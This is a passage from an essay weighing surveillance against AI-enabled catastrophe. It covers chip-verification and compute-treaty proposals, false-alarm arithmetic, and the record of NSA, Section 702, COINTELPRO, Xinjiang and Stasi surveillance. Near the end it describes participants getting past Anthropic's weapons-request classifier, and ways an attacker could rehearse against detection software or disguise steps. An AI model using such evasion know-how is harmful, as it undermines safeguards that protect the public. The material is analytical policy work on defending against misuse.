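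One person with an unrestricted copy of such a model might soon be able to do what once took a skilled team. Money would not be much of an obstacle, since 10,000 runs at the median price would cost about $1.7 million. But nothing in these tests comes close to devastation in Bostrom's sense. A company can usually rebuild its network from backups. To devastate civilization, an attacker would have to disable power, water or food distribution in many countries at once and keep them from recovering.

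Figures from the security firm VulnCheck suggest that the danger is growing but not yet out of control. The French technology site Clubic reported that by mid-November 2026, the year's count of newly recorded software flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number they exploit has also about doubled.

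Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they then have to repair them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. If that backlog persists, attackers with good models will have plenty of targets.

### Companies, chips and customers

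Governments would have to watch different people for each of these dangers. To slow a race to superintelligence, they would watch the developers. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialized chips, housed in data centers that are expensive, hard to hide and controlled by a fairly small number of companies. Inspectors could count the chips, read the electricity meters and question the engineers without learning anything about the general public.

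A strict liberal has little reason to object to this. Rawls includes the right to hold personal property among the basic liberties but expressly excludes the right to own the means of production, and a data center is a means of production. An ordinary public reason is therefore enough to justify licensing or inspecting one. The inspections should be designed so that inspectors cannot read customers' conversations, which may be on the same machines.

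Preventing attackers from getting help is more intrusive, because it requires watching customers. AI companies already do some of this. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. He also says that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggers a switch to a weaker model.

Monitoring by an AI company is less serious than state surveillance because a person can take their questions to another company. But people discuss their health, politics and religious doubts with chatbots, and the record can be as revealing as a diary. If a government required every company to keep these records and search them for signs of danger, it would be monitoring thought and association, much as it does when it wiretaps a phone. The milder alternative is to filter dangerous requests automatically and keep as few records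 as possible, though a company that keeps none may not notice an attacker who spreads a project over many innocent-looking questions.

Companies can watch customers only while the model stays on the companies' own computers. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy and remove its safeguards, and no company sees what they ask it. A government can intervene most easily before the release, when it has to deal with only one developer. Afterwards it would have to watch everyone who might have a copy, or concentrate on the physical resources attackers need.

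### Cheap to use, expensive to train

In 2025 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests. AISI says the gap has since narrowed, but warns that this result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. If they do, anyone could get an unrestricted copy of something like GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027.

Using a model is also quickly becoming cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Figures like this measure the price of running a model that somebody else has already trained, although people often cite them as evidence that anyone will soon be able to build advanced AI. The $168 for a typical attack on AISI's network is also a running cost, and excludes what OpenAI spent to create the model.

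Training a leading model has become more expensive because competitors keep using more chips, but matching an older model has become cheaper as researchers find more efficient methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The price of using a model has fallen much faster.

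Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model further on 1,000 worked examples, with reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. It works best when somebody has already paid to develop both a good base model and a better one to copy, so it spreads existing abilities more than it creates new ones.

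A lone attacker needs only to use an existing model, or at most adapt one, and a limit on large training runs does nothing about models whose weights are already public. Superintelligence will probably appear first at the companies with the most computing power, which are still few enough for a government to watch. Chip monitoring is therefore a much better answer to the Type-2a danger of superintelligence than to the Type-1 danger of lone attackers.

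### Whom the proposals would watch

The broadest proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which companies would need approval before deploying such systems. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

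In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require supervision of runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a registered facility open to inspectors. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

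Other researchers have concentrated on how inspectors could check such rules. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would keep enough records to show how a permitted training run produced that snapshot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track sales so that nobody could build a secret stockpile. The sample could be fairly small. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's chips and left a snapshot on each of them, inspecting 300 chips at random would catch it with a probability of

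1 − 0.99^300,

or about 95 percent. Shavit designed the scheme to leave consumer devices alone and to keep companies' models and data confidential.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would be watched |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and any system with a listed "precursor" trait | Mainly AI companies, but the wording covers anyone who possesses such a system |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs anywhere in the world, and research that would make small ones dangerous | Chip makers, owners of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, and some researchers |
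| Shavit's chip verification | Training runs that break whatever rules governments agree on | Chip makers and data centers |
| Monitoring by AI companies | Dangerous uses of models on the companies' own computers | Customers |

None of these proposals resembles the High-tech Panopticon, and the first three don't require anyone to read private messages. Chip verification is the easiest for a liberal to accept. It would also limit the inspectors' power, since they would learn little except whether a company had followed the rules.

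The Sanders–Casar bill is also a weak answer to a race because it would bind only one country. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate in 2023 to create an agency for AI, is open to a temporary pause that could last for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and unilateral. Bostrom's analysis supports the objection to a unilateral ban, since caution by one competitor may achieve little if the others carry on.

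### Would enforcement need illiberal powers?

Critics doubt that governments could limit their attention to a few companies. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the American bill punishes people for what a system could do instead of any harm it has done. According to the article, the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Two of the traits are the capacity to automate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill's sponsors say that current models can do both. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

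Read literally, the word "possess" would cover someone who keeps a capable open-weight model on a home computer. Prosecutors would probably start with the large companies, but to enforce the ban on possession fully, they would have to find out what is on private machines. Congress could remove much of the problem by limiting the ban to developers above a certain size. Casar has since said he wants a "skinny bill" covering only AI systems that design better AI, though Reason notes that the current bill doesn't define such systems.

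The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think policies that try to keep it out of most people's hands will fail. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and watching data centers becomes less useful as training gets cheaper. A government would need increasingly draconian measures to maintain the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that such policies would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on them. They would rather strengthen downstream defenses, such as software security and the screening of dangerous materials.

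Supporters of chip limits can reply that the limits apply to a very unusual product. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and almost nobody needs 16 of them at home. Most countries already forbid private citizens to own enriched uranium, and they don't need cameras in people's homes to enforce the ban. Supporters can also argue that cheaper training is a reason to start early. If control will need more intrusive measures every year, starting now would restrict liberty least, because control still means inspecting buildings. This resembles Bostrom's argument for acting early, except that the system built early would monitor data centers.

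The reply is strong for the next few years and weaker after that, as a rough calculation with MIRI's threshold shows. In training, an H100 performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 2 × 10^23 in a year. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. Sixteen chips would have needed roughly 2,500 years to do the same work. But if the computing required halves every eight months, those 2,500 years shrink to one after

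log₂(2,500) × 8 months,

which is about 90 months, or seven and a half years. A small group could then train a model as good as Grok 4 on hardware that the treaty leaves unregulated.

Either figure in that calculation could be wrong. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past gains in efficiency appear only in large training runs, so small groups may fall further behind than they would at the average rate. On the other hand, AI is starting to speed up AI research. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, the 90 months would become 45. Grok 4 is not a superintelligence, and matching it would not by itself endanger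 anyone, but the same arithmetic would apply to a more dangerous model, starting from when someone first trained it.

This explains why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Without new methods, 16 chips would stay harmless for much longer. But a ban on studying or publishing more efficient algorithms restricts freedom of thought far more directly than a data center inspection does. Even a strict liberal who would let a state suppress a weapons recipe would find it much harder to justify suppressing research on efficient training, because the same discovery can make a medical model cheaper, and because officials would have to read scientists' work to decide what to ban. Under MIRI's proposal, officials would monitor relatively few people, all of them specialists, and leave everyone else's conversations alone. If governments refused to restrict the research, though, they would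 eventually have to lower the chip limit until it covered ordinary computers, or abandon it and rely on other defenses.

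## Whether watching everyone would stop a rare attacker

Once a dangerous technology is in ordinary people's hands, a government can rely on defenses or try to find the few people who would misuse it. Universal monitoring is worth considering only if it would find them. Rawls allows a state to restrict a basic liberty to prevent a greater loss of liberty, and a system that fails to catch attackers prevents no such loss. Bostrom's argument also depends on whether monitoring would catch attackers, since he asks for near-perfect reliability.

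### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose again that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are preparing an attack, and that software flags 99 percent of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about eight million innocent people. Although the software classifies 99.9 percent of people correctly, someone it flags has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker.

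This happens because attackers are so rare. In general,

innocent people flagged per attacker = (false-alarm rate × innocent people) ÷ (detection rate × attackers).

Catching every attacker would lower the ratio by only 1 percent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter, and the software would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 to reach that ratio. He also mentions a milder policy, which would only keep people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment and materials. That would wrong innocent people far less, but it could not stop anyone from making a bomb out of glass and a battery.

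Eight million alarms may be tolerable in the High-tech Panopticon, because an alarm usually leads only to a look at the video and perhaps a conversation. If they all came in one day and each took an officer 15 minutes, about 250,000 officers could handle them in eight-hour shifts, which is not many for the whole world. Bostrom's variant with citizen reviewers would be more of a burden. If 100 people had to watch each clip and this many alarms came every day, everyone on Earth would have to watch a clip about every ten days.

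But the tag monitors its wearer continually, so false alarms accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per person per day, about 31 percent of innocent people would set off at least one alarm within a year. People would soon learn which harmless activities prompt a call from an officer, and many would avoid them.

A second check reduces the number of false alarms but lets more attackers through. Suppose officers clear 99 percent of the innocent people they check and mistakenly clear 1 percent of the attackers. About 80,000 innocent people then remain under suspicion, or ten for each attacker, but the number of undetected attackers rises from 80 to about 159. If each undetected attacker destroys a city and kills a million people, the second check leads to 79 million more deaths. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a chemistry teacher whose kitchen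 the software wrongly flags may also look suspicious to the officer.

Nobody could be sure of the 99 percent figure, either, because there are hardly any real attackers to test the software on. A government could stage attacks instead. If the system caught 300 staged attackers in a row, the government could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. But in the earlier example of a pathogen that needs only one release, police could miss no more than about 1 attacker in 800,000. To show that with the same confidence, they would have to catch about 2.4 million staged attackers without a miss, and the staged attacks would have to resemble ones that nobody has thought of yet. Citizens would therefore largely have to trust that the system works against the worst threats.

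### What partial surveillance buys

Bostrom's even spread over orders of magnitude, which explains why halving the apocalyptic residual would help so little, can also be used to estimate what imperfect surveillance is worth. If the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could fall anywhere in a range of *D* orders of magnitude, dividing the number of attackers by *r* reduces the risk by

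log₁₀ *r* / *D*.

For halving (*r* = 2), this gives Bostrom's 10 percent if the range is three orders of magnitude and his 5 percent if it is six. His examples run from a technology that lets one person kill a million people to one that lets them kill everybody, a range of about four orders of magnitude.

Although Bostrom does not apply this reasoning to surveillance, it holds there too, because an attacker whom the police stop does no more damage than one who never existed. If police stop 90 percent of attackers, they reduce the number left by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, and if they stop 99 percent, they reduce it by two orders.

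| Attackers stopped | Orders of magnitude covered | Risk removed if the range is 3 orders | If it is 4 orders | If it is 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 99% | 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 3 | up to 100% | 75% | 50% |

The figures in the table are for a case in which a Type-1 weapon exists, there would be enough attackers to devastate civilization at any point in the range if there were no police, each attacker tries once, and the police have the same chance of stopping each of them. The 100 percent figure is too generous. If 1,000 people attack and the police stop 99.9 percent of them on average, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through, and one may be enough to devastate civilization.

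If these assumptions are roughly right, partial surveillance gives partial protection. A Panopticon that stopped 99 percent of attackers would leave a third to two-thirds of the risk, which is a poor result for a system that records everyone, though not a useless one. Each tenfold reduction in the number of attackers who get through lowers the risk by the same amount, so going from stopping none to stopping 90 percent protects people as much as going from 90 to 99 percent.

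That favors starting with the least intrusive measures. If a government could stop 90 percent of attackers by watching laboratories, suppliers and known suspects, it would get half the benefit of a Panopticon that stopped 99 percent, without monitoring anyone else. It is much harder to judge whether the remaining half would justify monitoring everyone than whether the whole benefit would.

These percentages are averages over hypothetical weapons. For any particular weapon, the chance that the police stop enough attackers is usually close to either 0 or 100 percent. If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, stopping 99 percent of 8,000 achieves almost nothing, because 80 remain.

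### How many people want a catastrophe?

There are good reasons to doubt that as many as 8,000 people, or one in a million, want a catastrophe. Most terrorists use violence to get something else, so a government can sometimes bargain with them or meet part of their demands. Fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and they may be less competent and have fewer allies. An attacker also needs the knowledge and the means. A determined group already seems able to do terrible things, yet such things rarely happen. This suggests that they are harder to do than they look, that the people who want to do them are not very capable, or that existing prevention works better than people think.

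The point about competence doesn't apply to Bostrom's easy bomb, because by assumption anyone can make it. The bomb would also attract extortionists and people who just want to see what happens. Bostrom compares them to the criminal hackers who have shut down city services for ransom, though he accepts that far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon.

There is little research on this group. The philosopher Émile Torres collected examples of people who wanted humanity to end in *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), but examples cannot show how common such people are. Surveys can provide an estimate, but they count far too many people. In their research on what they call the "need for chaos", the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux found that about a quarter of American respondents agreed that society should be burned to the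 ground, though almost none of those people will ever try to do it.

How people have used existing weapons is probably a better guide. The Violence Project, an American research group, has counted about 200 public mass shootings in the United States since 1966 in which the attacker killed at least four people. Roughly 400 million people have been adults in the country during that time, so there has been around one such shooting for every two million adults, even though guns are easy to get.

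Airline pilots offer another comparison, because each has the means to kill hundreds of people. Investigators concluded that pilots had deliberately crashed airliners in Morocco in 1994, Namibia in 2013 and France in 2015, and they suspect the same in several other crashes. If about half a million people have worked as airline pilots since 1990, the three clear cases amount to about one pilot in 170,000, even though pilots are medically checked and carefully selected.

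Both rates suggest that Bostrom's figure is reasonable for people willing to kill many strangers. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would destroy a city, let alone civilization. A suicidal pilot may hardly think about the passengers, and most mass shooters have a particular school, workplace or group in mind. If only one in a hundred people willing to kill many strangers would use a weapon that destroys a city, the residual would be about 80 people instead of 8,000.

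A difference that large would change the case for surveillance. With a range of four orders of magnitude, a residual of 80 would remove about half the Type-1 risk without any surveillance, which is as much as a 99 percent Panopticon would remove from the original risk. It would also make false alarms much worse, since the same software would flag about 100,000 innocent people for every attacker. But one person is enough to release a pathogen, so doubts about the size of the residual are much less reassuring for biology than for the easy bomb.

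### What bulk collection has found

No country has tried anything like the High-tech Panopticon. The nearest well-studied program is the NSA's collection of nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. After Edward Snowden revealed the program, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the executive branch, examined it with access to classified material. Its chairman presented the findings to Congress in February 2014.

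Medine (2014) reported in *Statement of David Medine* that the program had shown "only minimal value" against terrorism. The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

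The records did give investigators extra leads on the contacts of people they already suspected, although this mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. They also helped to show that certain foreign plots had no connection to the United States. The board doubted that helping in cases where there is no threat to the country was a good enough reason for the government to collect all Americans' call records.

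One difficulty was the number of people an analyst could reach from a single suspicious telephone number. The rules allowed analysts to look at the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step beyond that. If each number had been in touch with 100 others, the three steps would cover about a million numbers. The board recommended stopping at two steps, which would still cover about 10,000, a lot of people to investigate because of one suspect.

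Research on how investigations begin supports the same conclusion. In 2014, New America, a Washington think tank, examined the cases of 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since the September 11 attacks. Informants, tips from the public and targeted intelligence started 59.6 percent of the investigations, according to PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn't stop terrorism, report claims*. The telephone records helped start 1.8 percent, and all NSA surveillance 7.5 percent. Ordinary foreign intelligence warrants, which name a particular target, were used in at least 21 percent, although New America could not tell whether they came at the beginning or later. The sample leaves out people whom the agencies stopped abroad and never brought to trial, so it probably understates how much foreign intelligence contributes.

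An earlier study, *Building on Clues* (2010), recommended training police to recognize terrorist activity during routine criminal investigations and making sure someone follows up the first clues. It also advised police to build good relations with local communities and avoid tactics that might alienate people. This advice matters for any system short of the full Panopticon, because if monitoring makes a community less willing to call the police, the government may lose more tips than it gains from the monitoring.

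Follow-up matters because investigators often already know the attacker's name. The FBI interviewed Tamerlan Tsarnaev in 2011 after a warning from Russia, found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. More data about everyone else would not have helped the FBI judge him correctly, and it might have left agents less time to assess him.

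Lone attackers are the hardest to find. The American Prospect's *Stopping Domestic Terror*, which discusses a study of 86 plots between 1999 and 2009, notes that conversations between conspirators often alert the authorities. A lone attacker has no accomplice to call and nobody who might inform on him. This is the best argument for a system that watches what people physically do, since methods that work against groups may fail against the apocalyptic residual. The poor record of telephone data therefore does not show that the Panopticon would fail, though it does show that a government can collect information about nearly everyone for years and still find almost nobody it was looking for.

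### The best cases for surveillance

Defenders of surveillance have often cited the number of plots that the authorities stopped. Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011), in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, credited those successes mostly to better intelligence gathering and information sharing under President George W. Bush. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*, President Obama later said surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats", a claim that New America called overblown. A count of foiled plots cannot settle whether surveillance works, because it does not show which method was necessary or how many attackers the authorities missed.

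The evidence is much better for a program known as Section 702, after the part of American law that authorizes it. It lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad whom they have individually selected. In PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the board's staff concluded that the country is safer with the program than without it, and gave examples:

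- Information from the program helped to uncover a plot inspired by the Islamic State against a well-known concert in Europe. Foreign police arrested the plotters before they could carry out a mass-casualty attack.
- In October 2023, it allowed the FBI to warn the Defense Department and host countries of a threat to American military bases.
- In the same year, the FBI stopped a possibly imminent attack by an American who had picked out specific infrastructure sites in the United States. Agents had searched the program's data for his communications after they first identified him, and they stopped him less than a month later.

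The program also helps counter the spread of advanced weapons. The director of the CIA told Congress in 2025 that it was responsible for 70 percent of the agency's successes in this area. Because that figure covers only successes, it doesn't show how many shipments the agency missed, which could be most of them.

The 2026 report is limited as evidence. Most of its examples come from the agencies themselves, and the public cannot check them. The staff also issued it without a full five-member board, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In its 2023 report, the board had also judged the program valuable, but it saw less value in the FBI's searches for Americans' communications. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes the board's statement in that report that the government had been unable to identify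 "a single criminal prosecution" arising from those searches. The 2026 report gives more weight to attacks that such searches helped to prevent, which need not lead to a prosecution.

Even if all the examples are accurate, they are evidence for watching selected people. The program had about 350,000 targets in 2025, or roughly one person in 23,000 worldwide, and officials needed a reason to choose each one. The American in the infrastructure case came to the FBI's attention before agents searched for him. A lone attacker with no links to a foreign target would probably never appear in the data.

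The staff report also suggests how hard it is to supervise searches on a large scale. The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' communications in 2025, 87 percent fewer than in 2023. Each search is now checked beforehand and audited twice afterwards. The staff thought these reforms had discouraged unnecessary searches, but worried that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for mistakes were also discouraging useful ones. If reviewing some 7,400 searches a year three times each is already a strain, human auditors could not review eight million alarms as carefully.

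### What AI changes

AI could do much of this checking. It could also read the content of messages, which the telephone program never collected, and recognize what people are doing on video. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that automated monitoring can be cheap and produce few false alarms, at least when engineers can say in advance what it should look for.

Live facial recognition can raise few false alerts, but it finds only people the police are already looking for. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised ten false alerts, eight of them about Black people. At that rate, a worldwide system would flag about 25,000 innocent people each time it scanned everyone, or three for each of the 8,000 attackers. However, the cameras check each face against a police watchlist. No such list exists for the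 apocalyptic residual, and a face does not reveal what someone is planning.

Filters on AI models have a task more like the Panopticon's, since they have to detect dangerous intentions in ordinary language. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It would have refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described a much cheaper version that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

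That is a large improvement in one year, but 0.05 percent is still 1 request in 2,000. Someone who made 20 requests a day would set off a false alarm about every 100 days on average, and biologists would set them off far more often. A visit from the police is much more serious than a refused request. The Panopticon would also have to recognize preparations for an attack that nobody has seen before, whereas the filter looks for known kinds of weapons.

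Software that tried to judge what people want as well as what they are making would do worse. If a quarter of the population will tell a pollster that society should burn, a system that looked for hatred of society would flag hundreds of millions of people. AI might learn to tell real plotters from people who are venting, but it would have very few real plotters to learn from.

Attackers also adapt. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a version of its filter, and four of the 339 participants beat all eight levels of the challenge. Attackers under the Panopticon would have fewer chances to experiment than these volunteers, who could try as often as they liked. Still, an attacker with a capable AI system could rehearse against a copy of the detection software, or disguise each step as an ordinary household task. He could also start a harmless craze that led thousands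 of people to imitate the preparations for an attack, which would overwhelm the officers with false alarms.

If one successful attacker's methods were published, they could help all the others, so the police might miss many people for the same reason. The earlier table's assumption that each attacker is equally likely to be stopped would then no longer hold. If better disguises reduced detection from 99 to 90 percent, 800 of the 8,000 attackers would get through instead of 80.

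## What governments have done with surveillance powers

A surveillance system that skilled attackers can fool may still work well against ordinary people, who do not practise evading it. The turnkey objection is about these people, and it depends on two factual claims: that officials come to use surveillance powers for new purposes, and that the powers are hard to take back.

### How the FBI's targets multiplied

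The FBI began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. By 1968 it had extended the program to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organizations and the student left. Senator Church's committee counted 2,370 operations that headquarters had approved before the program ended in 1971. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired and encouraged violence between rival groups.

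The committee's final report (1976) also describes investigations that continued after the reasons for them no longer held. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organization, for communist links. In the first year it learned that the group had a "strong tendency" to avoid communists, but it kept investigating for more than 25 years. It justified tapping Martin Luther King's telephone by citing an adviser's suspected communist ties. Agents then bugged his hotel rooms, and in 1964 the FBI mailed him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself.

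William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence division, told the committee that he had never heard anyone ask whether the program was legal or ethical. This fits Sanchez's worry about officials who are too sure of their own judgment. But COINTELPRO is evidence of misuse, not totalitarianism, since Americans kept voting, suing and publishing throughout. Labor also limited the program, which averaged about three operations a week, because agents had to plan each one.

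### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702 is a more recent and much better documented case. Agencies use it to collect foreigners' messages, including their exchanges with Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name without a warrant. The rules allow a search only if it is likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

Agents broke those rules on a large scale. By 2016 officials had already promised more training, but in 2018 the surveillance court reported thousands of improper searches, including batches covering more than 70,000 people, according to CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023). PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence* (2023) describes a court order that found agents had improperly searched for information on the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 6 attack on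 the Capitol. The Brennan Center notes that they had also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A coalition statement published by the privacy group EPIC (2023) quotes the oversight board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021.

The FBI replied that these violations came before a series of corrections begun in 2021. Later figures support this claim. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, still 94 percent below 2022. The fact sheet puts compliance at 98.9 percent, so roughly 80 of the 2025 searches would have broken the rules. CyberScoop's *FBI queries for Americans’ digital data drops* explains that the 3.4 million searches reported for 2021, often compared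 with these figures, included duplicates and that the FBI has since changed how it counts.

Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to PCLOB. A government that wanted to watch its opponents would make searches like these, but the increase doesn't prove misuse, since foreign spies do target such people.

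Nobody has shown that the FBI harassed the people it searched for, as it did its targets under COINTELPRO. PCLOB judged in 2014 that the program would be a "relatively poor vehicle" for repressing dissent, because the agencies may not target Americans or deliberately collect purely domestic messages. The later abuses are consistent with that judgment. Agents misused the database, but it did not contain most of what Americans say to each other. The High-tech Panopticon would record those conversations too.

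Congress has also widened the program's purposes through ordinary legislation. In 2024 it authorized collection on international drug trafficking and allowed officials to use the data to vet foreign travelers. Voters may well approve of both changes. Safeguards against rogue officials do not prevent this kind of expansion, which is probably more common than secret abuse.

### Records in the hands of hostile rulers

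The clearest case of a new ruler inheriting a previous government's surveillance system comes from the Netherlands. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept an unusually thorough population register that included religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to help find Jews. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson discuss the case in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001). About three-quarters of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with roughly 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The register does not explain the whole difference, because the Germans also ran the Netherlands more directly than Belgium or France and ordered Jews there to register again in 1941. The officials who built the original register had not intended any harm, but their intentions did not protect the people listed in it once the Germans controlled it.

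The Chinese government built its surveillance system in Xinjiang for control from the beginning. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' app and reverse-engineered it with help from a security company. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the app directed officers' attention to 36 types of people, including those who seldom used their front door, consumed too much electricity or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". According to leaked police documents published that year under the name China Cables, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the detention camps.

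IJOP is therefore evidence of what happens when police look for dangerous people before they have done anything and nobody can challenge the definition of danger. It is not an example of a limited system that changed hands. China's official aim was to prevent terrorism, much like the aim of the Panopticon. China sent almost two-thirds of the people its software flagged that week to the camps, while Bostrom's freedom officers would usually just look at the video. The flagging software could be quite similar in both cases, but the response differs, and a government can change the response by giving an order.

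It is harder to establish whether such tools keep a regime in power. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this for facial recognition in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. To find out whether the purchases worked, the economists looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and found that it led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. The suppliers benefited too, releasing about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a government contract.

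The study uses weather, which the government does not control, to make it less likely that calm places simply bought more cameras. It cannot rule out that places with more facial recognition also had better-funded police or stricter censorship. Censorship is a particular problem because the data come from news reports, so a protest kept out of the news would look the same as one that was prevented. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases prevent unrest.

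### Harm without an arrest

Strict liberals claim that surveillance damages freedom of thought and association even if the police never act on it. East Germany offers a test of this claim. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 190,000 informers, or one for every 90 people. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. People's lives in these counties were otherwise much alike, but each district office recruited informers at its own rate. Many years after reunification, people in counties that had had more informers per person still trusted strangers and institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed.

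The districts differed in other ways, since each had its own party leaders, who could have affected the economy. The study also can't separate the effects of being watched from the effects of what the Stasi did with its information, which included ruining careers and friendships. The informers were colleagues, neighbors and sometimes spouses. Many victims learned who had informed on them only when the files opened in 1992, so part of the lost trust may come from that discovery. Being watched by a camera doesn't involve that kind of betrayal, so the Panopticon might do less damage to trust between neighbors, though not necessarily to trust in the state.

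Jonathon Penney studied a much milder case in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as Al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising, but after the first Snowden stories in June 2013 they dropped by between 20 and 30 percent, depending on the comparison, and then kept declining. Reading an encyclopedia is innocent, and it is close to the center of what Rawls means by freedom of thought.

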